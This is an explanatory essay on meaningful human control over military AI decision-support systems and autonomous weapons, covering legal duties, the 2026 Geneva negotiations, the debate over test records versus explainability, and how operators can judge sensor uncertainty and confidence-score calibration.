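# Meaningful human control: understanding a machine's uncertainty, assumptions and biases before acting on its output

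## What the requirement is and where it came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to be truly responsible for what they use it to do. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and researchers have since taken it up, though they often disagree about what it requires. The knowledge requirement is that anyone who acts on a machine's output can judge how much to rely on it for the decision they face. To do that, they need some understanding of the sensors, data, assumptions and systematic errors behind the output.

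Suppose a computer in a command post receives video from a drone. It draws a box around a vehicle on the screen and labels it "85% confidence: enemy vehicle". The officer on duty can request an artillery strike, but would want to know a good deal first, and the label provides almost none of that information.

- What did the camera pick up, how long ago, and through how much dust or cloud?
- What does the 85% refer to? A confidence score is the number a model attaches to an output to express how strongly it favours it, and it reflects how closely the object resembles patterns in earlier data. It equals the chance of being right only if the model has good calibration, meaning that stated confidence agrees with the actual frequency of being right, and somebody would have to check that in conditions like today's.
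- What makes the vehicle "enemy"? A camera can measure shape and speed. Hostility is an inference from them, or from something else such as the direction of travel.
- Which vehicles does the model tend to get wrong? If it often mistakes tractors for armoured cars, it matters whether farmers are out in the fields.
- What is missing from the picture altogether, such as a family in the house behind?

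Armed forces hope for outputs that do more than identify an object. In its remarks on Arthur Holland Michel's report for the Red Cross, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a tool that predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank, classes it as a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The 85% could at best apply to the identification, not to the threat assessment or the recommendation.

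### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The officer's tool is a decision support system, which is software that informs a human decision with analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Navigation apps are also decision support systems. Military versions detect objects in drone footage, estimate the damage a weapon would do to its surroundings, match faces to identities and propose which weapon to use against which target. Some are used for planning that takes months, and others for air defence, where a crew has seconds. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

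The question of understanding arises for both decision support systems and autonomous weapons. Holland Michel points out that many of the same components, such as automatic target recognition, could be used in either. A person using decision support can weigh each output as it comes, but the person who switches on an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand how its target recognition will behave over a whole area and for as long as the weapon runs. That person needs the same knowledge as the decision-support user, and arguably more, because they will not get to look at each target.

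Decision support systems can also blur the line. Suppose a single system detects the target, rates the threat and picks the weapon. The person at the end can only approve or reject the result, and Holland Michel thinks that with a sufficiently complex system, this comes down to whether to trust the system at all.

How hard it is to get this knowledge depends partly on how the software works. In rule-based software, people write the rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a formula, and the same input always gives the same output. A rule-based missile warning tool checks a short list of criteria (size, altitude, speed, trajectory), so if it raises a false alarm, an engineer can find the rule responsible. In machine learning, developers supply examples instead, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, sometimes millions of them,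 until its answers fit the examples. A missile detector of this kind responds to how closely a new object matches the "missiles" in its training data. Its developers never wrote down what counts as a missile, so an engineer has no written definition to check.

Holland Michel also calls learned models non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. This is true of some models, but an image classifier whose developers have frozen its numbers will normally give the same answer to the same image. The practical problem is predicting its answer to an image taken from a slightly different angle or in different light, because the software contains no list of the changes that matter. He cites a US Air Force targeting model to show the effect of subtle differences in data collection. Its supposed success rate was 90%, but its actual rate was nearer 25%. Rule-based software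 can also become hard to understand, simply because of its size. Some rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as their designers added rules.

### How knowledge became part of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note had described the move from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal provided the controlling system applied the laws of war properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that a promise of "human control" meant little if these two statements could both be government policy, and called on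 the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. The paper came out on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

Article 36 listed three requirements: information, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Under information, it asked that operators and planners know the target area, the objectives of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and "why any specific object has been suggested as a target". The last item covers the grounds for a machine's suggestion as well as the suggestion itself, and it is central to what later writers say about understanding an output. The group also noted that the usual argument for the lawfulness of existing automatic weapons, such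 as ship-mounted anti-missile guns, already depended on operators understanding how the sensors worked and controlling where and for how long the weapons ran. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

The idea spread before people agreed on what it meant. By 2014 it was a major theme when states discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum in Geneva. That year the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over a weapon, others control over certain of its functions. The difference matters a great deal for what a person needs to know, because someone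 can understand how a weapon works in general and have little idea what it will do in a particular village on a particular afternoon.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, worried that "meaningful human control" would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They looked at what campaigners had asked for and how people control existing weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they arrived at three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible.

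Horowitz and Scharre's best example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors and may have only seconds to act, yet they say the pilot still has meaningful human control. If that is right, relying on a machine does not by itself mean losing control. Presumably the pilot has control because pilots train on their radar and know what it can and cannot tell apart. The example would be less convincing if the radar's classifications came from a model that nobody could inspect. Horowitz and Scharre were describing good practice, and in remarks to states that April, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether the treaty forum should adopt the concept.

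A year later Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes argue that the user has to understand three things: the outcome they want, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. They reason that technology turns somebody's intention into a result in a particular setting, so a user who doesn't understand all three can't reliably predict the result. This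 also gives a rough way to tell when control is weakening, because a commander's ability to foresee outcomes will tend to fall as the weapon becomes less predictable and less transparent, and as it operates in more complex surroundings, over a wider area and for longer. Roff and Moyes left the question of how much foresight is enough to political negotiation.

The most developed philosophical version came from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* derives two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will and moral responsibility, which asks what kind of control over one's conduct makes one responsible for it. The tracking condition requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. If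 a commander would call off a strike because an ambulance has pulled up, but the system carries on exactly as before, it fails this condition. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome of a system's operation back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

Both conditions depend on knowledge. Nobody can tell whether a system tracks the right reasons without knowing which facts affect its output. Tracing achieves little if it leads to a person who could not have known what the system could do, since that person would have a good excuse. But "at least one human along the chain" could be an engineer who left the project years ago. Article 36 put the burden on the people who plan and carry out each attack, and Roff and Moyes placed it at the tactical level, with the commander who has to make the legal judgement. An engineer may know all about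 the tractors, but that won't help the officer with the vehicle on the screen unless the knowledge reaches the command post.

Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that people now use the term "meaningful human control" in many contexts besides weapons, generally to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Amoroso and Tamburrini remark in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even those who favour the requirement have not agreed on what it demands.

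### Holland Michel's argument

The ICRC commissioned Holland Michel's report because decision support had received little attention compared with autonomous weapons. He drew on interviews with experts and published research, and the conclusions are his own. He starts from the claim that software never makes a decision. Even a person who does exactly what the system proposes has decided to do so. People must therefore be able to judge correctly whether the system is right.

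He gives an example for each half. In the first, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disregarded a warning system that wrongly showed incoming missiles, and so helped to prevent a retaliatory strike. In the second, a system correctly detects an enemy soldier, but the soldier is *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for instance through wounds or surrender), so an attack would be illegal. Better detection would have spared Petrov his dilemma, but it would not help in the second case, where the error is to assume that a correct detection also settles whether an attack is legal.

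To decide well in both situations, Holland Michel argues, people must be able to gauge uncertainty, assumptions and bias in relation to the particular decision. Uncertainty is doubt about whether an output is true or suitable, and it can come from the sensors, data, model, display or user. An assumption is a rule, written by people or learned from data, that gives a measured quantity its meaning. For example, the number of calls between two phones is a count, and the rule that frequent calls mean membership of the same organisation is an assumption. A system is biased if it systematically errs more on some kinds of people, objects or settings than on others. Holland Michel holds that every output carries some uncertainty, assumptions and bias, so the user has to work out whether these could change the right decision in the case at hand.

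He also claims that this gets harder as systems grow more complex. Each new data source adds its own errors, and once software has fused several sources, no single figure expresses the total uncertainty well. Each task the software takes over also brings in assumptions that a person used to make. A simple tool might show only that a vehicle is travelling faster than those around it, and leave the analyst to decide whether that matters. A more ambitious one might mark the vehicle as hostile because it is driving abnormally, has come from a certain district and appeared shortly after an attack. The mark the analyst sees then rests on at least three assumptions. Machine learning makes the assumptions even harder to identify, because they are spread across a model's internal numbers and nobody chose them individually. Holland Michel concludes that the spread of such systems is likely to hinder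 human judgement and "significantly shrink the space for human intervention".

He supports this argument with illustrations but little direct measurement. He acknowledges that relatively few studies have examined how people cope with decision support based on machine learning, and that even fewer have done so in military settings. Counting assumptions does not show how much harm they do. A complex system may well be wrong less often than the analyst it replaces, and he grants that armed forces want these tools because they expect faster, more consistent and less error-prone decisions. But it seems hard to dispute the narrower point that people cannot correct for assumptions they don't know about, and that systems hide more assumptions when they merge more steps into one output.

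The ICRC largely accepts the diagnosis. It warns that users may be willing to engage with an output but "simply unable" to, and it urges caution above all with tools that recommend actions or make predictions. It thinks decision support can help commanders meet their duty to consider all available information if it is properly designed and used, so it does not ask armed forces to give it up. It wants users to have time to deliberate and to be able to understand and challenge outputs, including their uncertainties, assumptions and biases, in the circumstances of use. It suggests, among other measures, letting users check an output against a second source. It also thinks that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess the available information before deciding that something is a lawful target.

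### Trusting too much and too little

People who have this information may still trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong or insufficient. Holland Michel gives the example of the air defence crews who shot down civilian airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The crews probably knew that their target recognition systems did not take in data from air traffic control, which was an obvious reason for doubt, but they apparently still believed that they were firing at hostile military aircraft. This is an inference about what the crews knew and believed.

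Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a user rejects a machine's output even though it is right. In Holland Michel's hypothetical example, a system warns that people who may be civilians are near the site of a proposed strike. The warning is correct, but the user ignores it because the system's earlier warnings of this kind were false. He notes that even a single faulty output can make operators more likely to disregard later ones, although the system may still be very likely to be right the next time.

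Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means following an output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. General advice about how far to trust a system will not achieve this. An officer whose instructors have stressed that the software makes mistakes may well notice when it labels a tractor as an armoured car, but may then dismiss its correct warning that a family is in the house. To treat those two outputs differently, the officer has to know something about how the system produces each one.

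## What the rules demand, and whether a good record can replace understanding

The officer's artillery request is governed by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks. It imposes duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 requires them to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one.

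The obligation to understand a classifier comes from the word "verify", since the rules don't explicitly require anyone to know how one works. An officer who checks a target by reading a label has verified very little unless there is reason to think the label is informative about that type of vehicle in that type of place. How much more the officer has to do depends on what is feasible, which states generally take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew under missile attack therefore has much more latitude than a planning team that has had three weeks and never asked where the developers tested the model.

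The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, so it does not bind them, but the ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty to verify as binding on every party to a conflict. It is less clear how far down the ranks of an army the duty reaches. Switzerland once held that the precautions in Article 57 applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. On a narrow reading, an analyst who passes a label up the chain of command neither plans nor decides on an attack. The commander who approves the strike may then carry the legal duty, even though any knowledge of the software lies with the analyst.

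Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is unsettled whether software that only gives advice counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare under that article.

### Political commitments, national policies and the AI Act

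More recent texts mention understanding explicitly. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. It calls on states to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", so that they can make judgements suited to the context and automation bias is reduced. This applies to both the officer at the screen and the commander, and to decision support as well as weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not define how much understanding is sufficient.

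The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, binds the department's own staff and commands. It requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and training must teach operators and commanders how the system's autonomy works, and what its limits are, in realistic conditions. American delegations have long preferred "judgment" to "control", because a commander can exercise judgment once, when launching a weapon, without controlling what it does afterwards. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a program that only labels vehicles for an officer with a separate gun seems to fall largely outside it.

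British policy has moved a long way from the 2011 doctrine note that Article 36 complained about. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence made understanding one of its five principles for military AI. Systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers have to build in the means of understanding them. The mention of outputs matters because someone can know a system's general limitations and still misread a particular output. The ministry concedes that some learned models are hard to explain fully, and in those cases it wants to be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable. A record of tested outputs could therefore, apparently, partly replace an explanation. A later government can change this policy.

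The most detailed requirement is in a civilian law, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people at borders. The people who oversee such a system must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", to interpret its output correctly, to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard or override the output or stop the system. The company that provides the system must make this possible. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article places duties on the overseers themselves.

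Under the original Act, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European law will protect job applicants from poorly understood rankings before any comparable rule protects the family in the house behind the vehicle.

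### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, might have closed this gap. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, said that states should ensure that people understand a system's "capabilities and limitations", and its likely effects in different circumstances, by testing it realistically and by training operators and the chain of command. States should also take measures against automation bias and against bias in data sets, and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". Under the draft, the people responsible for using a weapon had to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, partly through limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.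 Ten years earlier, Roff and Moyes had said that much the same variables make outcomes hard to foresee.

The draft report of July 2026 was more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how such weapons operate. The ICRC urged states to keep all these provisions. At the group's March session, campaigners had already asked for more. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for states to negotiate the text into a legally binding instrument and recommended deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the part on testing, training and bias.

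On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision. He explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new draft would require only that a weapon's effects "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He called this a small amendment, but it could let a state meet the requirement with a good manual that nobody on duty has read. A requirement that operators understand the effects would not be met in that case. The chair was right that no government can guarantee what an officer understands, but a government can train and examine its officers, which is roughly the approach of the Political Declaration and the December draft.

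The report lost more language in the final hours of the talks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the official date of adoption as 4 September, although the delegates stopped the clock and finished early the next morning. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

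The weaker requirement survived. Presenting the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said its safeguards rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Some states also made clear that they thought they had conceded little. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict), according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

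The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not include the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a panel on the retreat from "meaningful" among the events for the September session.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, considered whether to turn the report into law. A majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol but did not get one, because the United States and Russia opposed it and any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument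 or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who is openly critical of the result, sees no clear content in what remained. The conference therefore added little on human control or understanding, and the September wording is still the fullest that states have agreed.

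Even a strong text would have left out much of the problem, because the group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons. The officer with the labelled vehicle has a decision support system, so the requirements that apply are the general duty to verify and, in some countries, a policy or a political promise.

### The case for trusting a good record

The September cuts removed terms used by both sides of an older dispute about whether a good record can replace understanding. A record of tests could establish predictability and reliability, whereas explainability and traceability concern how an output came about. If a system's record is good enough, it isn't obvious why anyone should also need explainability and traceability.

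Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it acts. Lithium has helped people with bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on persuasive but mistaken theories of how the body works. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, checking that a system is accurate can matter more than being able to explain its results.

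The argument also applies to armed forces. Soldiers use laser rangefinders and satellite navigation without knowing the physics. Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, could probably not describe the radar's signal processing. High stakes can even be a reason to rely on a good record. Suppose that in fair trials a classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one once in a thousand cases, while tired analysts do so once in fifty. A commander who rejects the classifier because nobody can explain it will probably kill more civilians, so it would be odd to call that the more responsible choice.

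An explanation can also do harm. An operator who partly understands a model may feel entitled to overrule it, and be wrong more often than if they had accepted its output.

### Why clean strikes do not prove compliance

Holland Michel and the Red Cross reply that even a run of strikes without civilian harm would not show that the people involved had met their duties. The duties in Article 57 concern what people do before an attack, given what they know or could find out. A commander who shells a house on a hunch and hits only soldiers has still failed to verify the target. An attack that kills civilians may also be lawful if the commander took care. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used this kind of test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, it asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances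 of the actual perpetrator" could have expected.

This seems right as law, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A defender of the record can answer that relying on a well-tested instrument is very different from acting on a hunch. Commanders have long relied on scouts and informants whose reports had proved accurate, and a reasonably well-informed person does the same. If the record is good, consulting the system may be one of the feasible ways to verify a target. The ICRC mainly objects to relying on a single system's output alone. So it matters a great deal what a given record shows.

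A run of strikes without civilian harm is weak evidence that the software is safe. If every strike carried a 5% chance of harming civilians, there would still be about a one in thirteen chance of fifty clean strikes in a row (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). To rule out a harm rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an army would need about 300 comparable strikes without harm. It would also need to confirm that there was no harm, which often requires a visit to the site. If experienced officers rejected one in ten recommendations, the record reflects their judgment as well as the software's performance, and may be a poor guide to how the software would do with a less experienced crew.

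Controlled trials are much better evidence than strikes, because the testers know the right answers and can run thousands of cases. Anyone who argues that a good record can replace understanding should want trials, and London's argument is about this kind of evidence.

### Whether today resembles the tests

Both sides can accept most of this, but they disagree about whether a system's conditions of use match its test conditions. If they match closely, an officer can learn from a good test record most of what an explanation could provide, but otherwise the record describes a different situation.

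In medicine, a drug trial specifies the patients, the dose and the disease, and the licence follows those terms. Doctors who prescribe lithium may not know why it works, but they know that the effective dose is close to the toxic one, that dehydration and some common medicines can raise the level of lithium in the blood, and that patients need regular blood tests. This is knowledge of capabilities and limitations in the Political Declaration's sense. The drug example therefore shows that a user can do without understanding the mechanism, but not that a user can ignore the limits of the evidence.

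Relying on a match between test conditions and real use is also much riskier in war than in medicine. An infection can become resistant to a drug, but enemies deliberately look for what a sensor misses. They may repaint their vehicles, and they have good reason to resemble civilians. The fighting can also move from desert to town, or from summer into winter. The Air Force targeting model that Holland Michel describes failed because of subtle differences in data collection. Directive 3000.09 responds to this problem by requiring tests against adversaries who adapt. The ICRC wanted the Geneva text to keep its requirement of testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", but neither requirement can cover conditions that nobody thought of.

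Some facts that determine whether an attack is lawful change too fast for any test to capture. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Even if a classifier identified the bus correctly every time, an attack on it could be lawful in the morning and unlawful in the afternoon. The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. A test record stays valid for longer when the weapon's tasks are limited in this way. An earlier version of the Geneva draft included such a restriction, but states had removed it by July.

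Understanding how a system works is most valuable in conditions its record doesn't cover. An officer who knows that a detector relies on the contrast between a warm engine and cool ground can expect trouble on a hot afternoon, even if nobody has yet recorded a failure in the heat. The record can reveal the problem only after enough mistakes. With learned models, though, even the developers may be unable to say what the model relies on. In that case, insisting on a full explanation would mean giving up the system. Sometimes that may be the right decision, but it is harder to justify for a task such as spotting ships on open water, where conditions vary little and testers can check thousands of cases.

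For a narrow task in familiar conditions, a good record can replace knowledge of the mechanism, but somebody in the chain still has to know what the record covers and compare that with the situation in front of them. This is less than campaigners sometimes seem to want from "explainability", but more than most of the texts guarantee. The rest of the legal judgement remains, because an accuracy figure for vehicles can't be used to determine whether the crew has surrendered, or how many civilians a commander may put at risk to destroy one tank.

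### Doubts that such control is possible

All of this assumes that a person with the right knowledge can use it, which Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts. In *The (Im)possibility of Meaningful Human Control for Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes three human limits. People who work with a machine through an interface tend to defer to the machine or lose track of what it is doing. The systems draw on more data than anyone can review. And once a machine takes over identification and targeting, its speed leaves people little time to reflect.

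Her deeper objection, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), is that the technology also shapes the person who is supposed to control it. An operator who spends months looking at boxes, labels and scores starts to see the situation in those terms, and the technical question of whether the classification is good enough replaces the moral question of whether to kill these people. If so, telling the operator more about error rates would not restore control, and might strengthen the habit of treating the decision as technical.

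The first part of the critique depends on circumstances. Air defence crews may have seconds and planners may have months, so they are unlikely to be equally helpless. Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine and whether training changes this. The deeper objection is harder to test, because it isn't clear what operators would do differently if Schwarz were right. It also seems to imply that commanders who relied on maps, radar and casualty estimates lacked control, since these have long presented people as symbols and numbers. Few would accept that conclusion. Schwarz could answer that a map doesn't propose whom to attack. That difference makes her case stronger for systems that recommend targets than for those that only display them.

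Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reached a similar conclusion about civilian government. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm by making faulty systems look safe. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the use is justified and that the proposed oversight works in practice. By that standard, Directive 3000.09 and the British principles are incomplete, since they require training and understandable systems but don't make deployment depend on evidence that operators can catch the errors.

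If Schwarz is right, states could as reasonably keep the requirement and refuse to use systems that people cannot control as relax it. Her reaction to the November conference suggests that she favours keeping it. Løvold quotes her as calling the conference a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life", and she would be unlikely to make that complaint if she thought human control was already hopeless everywhere.

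## Working out how uncertain an output is

Before the label "85% confidence: enemy vehicle" reaches the officer, the picture has gone through a camera, a radio link, often a program that merges several sources, a set of settings, a model and a screen. Errors can arise at each stage, but the 85% reflects only what happened inside the model. Many useful questions about the other stages are ordinary, and somebody in the unit may be able to answer them within minutes.

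### From the sensor to the screen

A daylight camera cannot record what is under a roof, and a heat camera may miss a truck that has stood cold all night. Holland Michel points out in a report for the ICRC that when a sensor can't detect hidden objects, their absence from the data doesn't prove that they aren't there. The officer's screen would look the same with or without a family in the house behind the vehicle. The officer can ask what the sensor could have missed. The sensor's specifications give part of the answer, and a second look with a different sensor, or from the ground, may give the rest. Positions also need checking. Early in the Iraq war, US forces often located targets with coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres, so a target could be anywhere in a circle of about three hectares.

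Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images have their own sources of error. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, lists several, including grainy noise, objects that block each other, and "layover", in which the tops of tall objects appear shifted towards the radar and cover whatever stands there. A tank also produces a different pattern of echoes when it turns. Few officers could spot these problems by eye, so they would need to ask an imagery analyst.

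An output's uncertainty also depends on the condition of the data. Dust or a weak radio link can spoil an image, and a delay can make it out of date. A time stamp and the link's error log will usually show these problems. Deliberate falsification is harder to detect because it need not lower the quality of the data. For example, a good inflatable tank can produce a sharp image and perhaps a high confidence score. Enemies can also broadcast fake radio signals or post fake videos. The officer can ask who else could have produced the signal, and the best way to check is to consult another source that the enemy would have had to deceive separately.

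When software merges sources, an officer needs to know whether their errors are independent. Suppose a heat camera and a radar each raise a false alarm on 5% of civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of them. If the same vehicles trigger false alarms in both, such as lorries with hot engines and steel frames, the figure could be close to 5%, and the sensors' agreement means very little. The software may also have matched a radar track to the wrong vehicle in the video. An officer can check for either problem only if the system keeps the original data and shows what each source contributed.

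People also make mistakes when entering settings. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Holland Michel notes that operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the hospital being misidentified as a Taliban compound. Having a second person sign a checklist before the mission would show whether the list had been loaded.

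Some newer detectors search for whatever the user types, which makes the wording another setting. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such detectors on farm images, reports that the same object may score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. If the software hides everything below 0.5, the wording determines whether the object appears. An operator would need to know the exact wording, the cut-off, and whether anyone has tested that combination.

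For the model itself, the main question is what its developers trained and tested it on. A useful test report breaks the results down by vehicle type, region, sensor and viewing angle. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers and the US Army Research Laboratory, lists resolution, lighting, angle, street layout and types of vehicle among the differences that make detectors worse in a new place. The researchers added artificial images in the style of the new region to the training data, which improved detection there by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone. It is often unclear which difference makes a detector worse. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), existing benchmarks for aerial images cannot separate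 the causes.

The model may also receive a much less detailed picture than the officer sees. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that three of its eleven main models take in every picture at a fixed size of 224 or 336 pixels. If software shrank a video frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 336, a vehicle 40 pixels wide on the officer's screen would be seven pixels wide for the model. The developer can say what size the model receives, and whether the software first cuts the frame into tiles to avoid this loss of detail.

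A correct result can still mislead because of how a screen presents it. Holland Michel lists confusing displays among the causes of two friendly-fire shootdowns in Iraq and of a US warship's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air flight 655, which killed 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude only as a number, so they had to compare successive readings to find the trend. An operator who can call up the underlying readings and knows what the display leaves out has some protection against this kind of error.

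### What a confidence score measures

To classify an object, a typical model computes a raw score for every possible label. A standard formula then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest appears on the screen as the confidence. Nothing in this calculation ensures that outputs marked 85% are right 85% of the time, even though the number looks like a probability. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network for detecting vehicles in images whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

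To find out whether scores match reality, testers need outputs for which they know the right answer. They group the outputs by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − p|

The sum runs over all groups. N is the total number of outputs, n the number in a group, a the share of the group that is right, and p the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a test has 200 outputs. In one group of 100, the average confidence is 85% but 70 are right. In the other group, the average confidence is 65% and 60 are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

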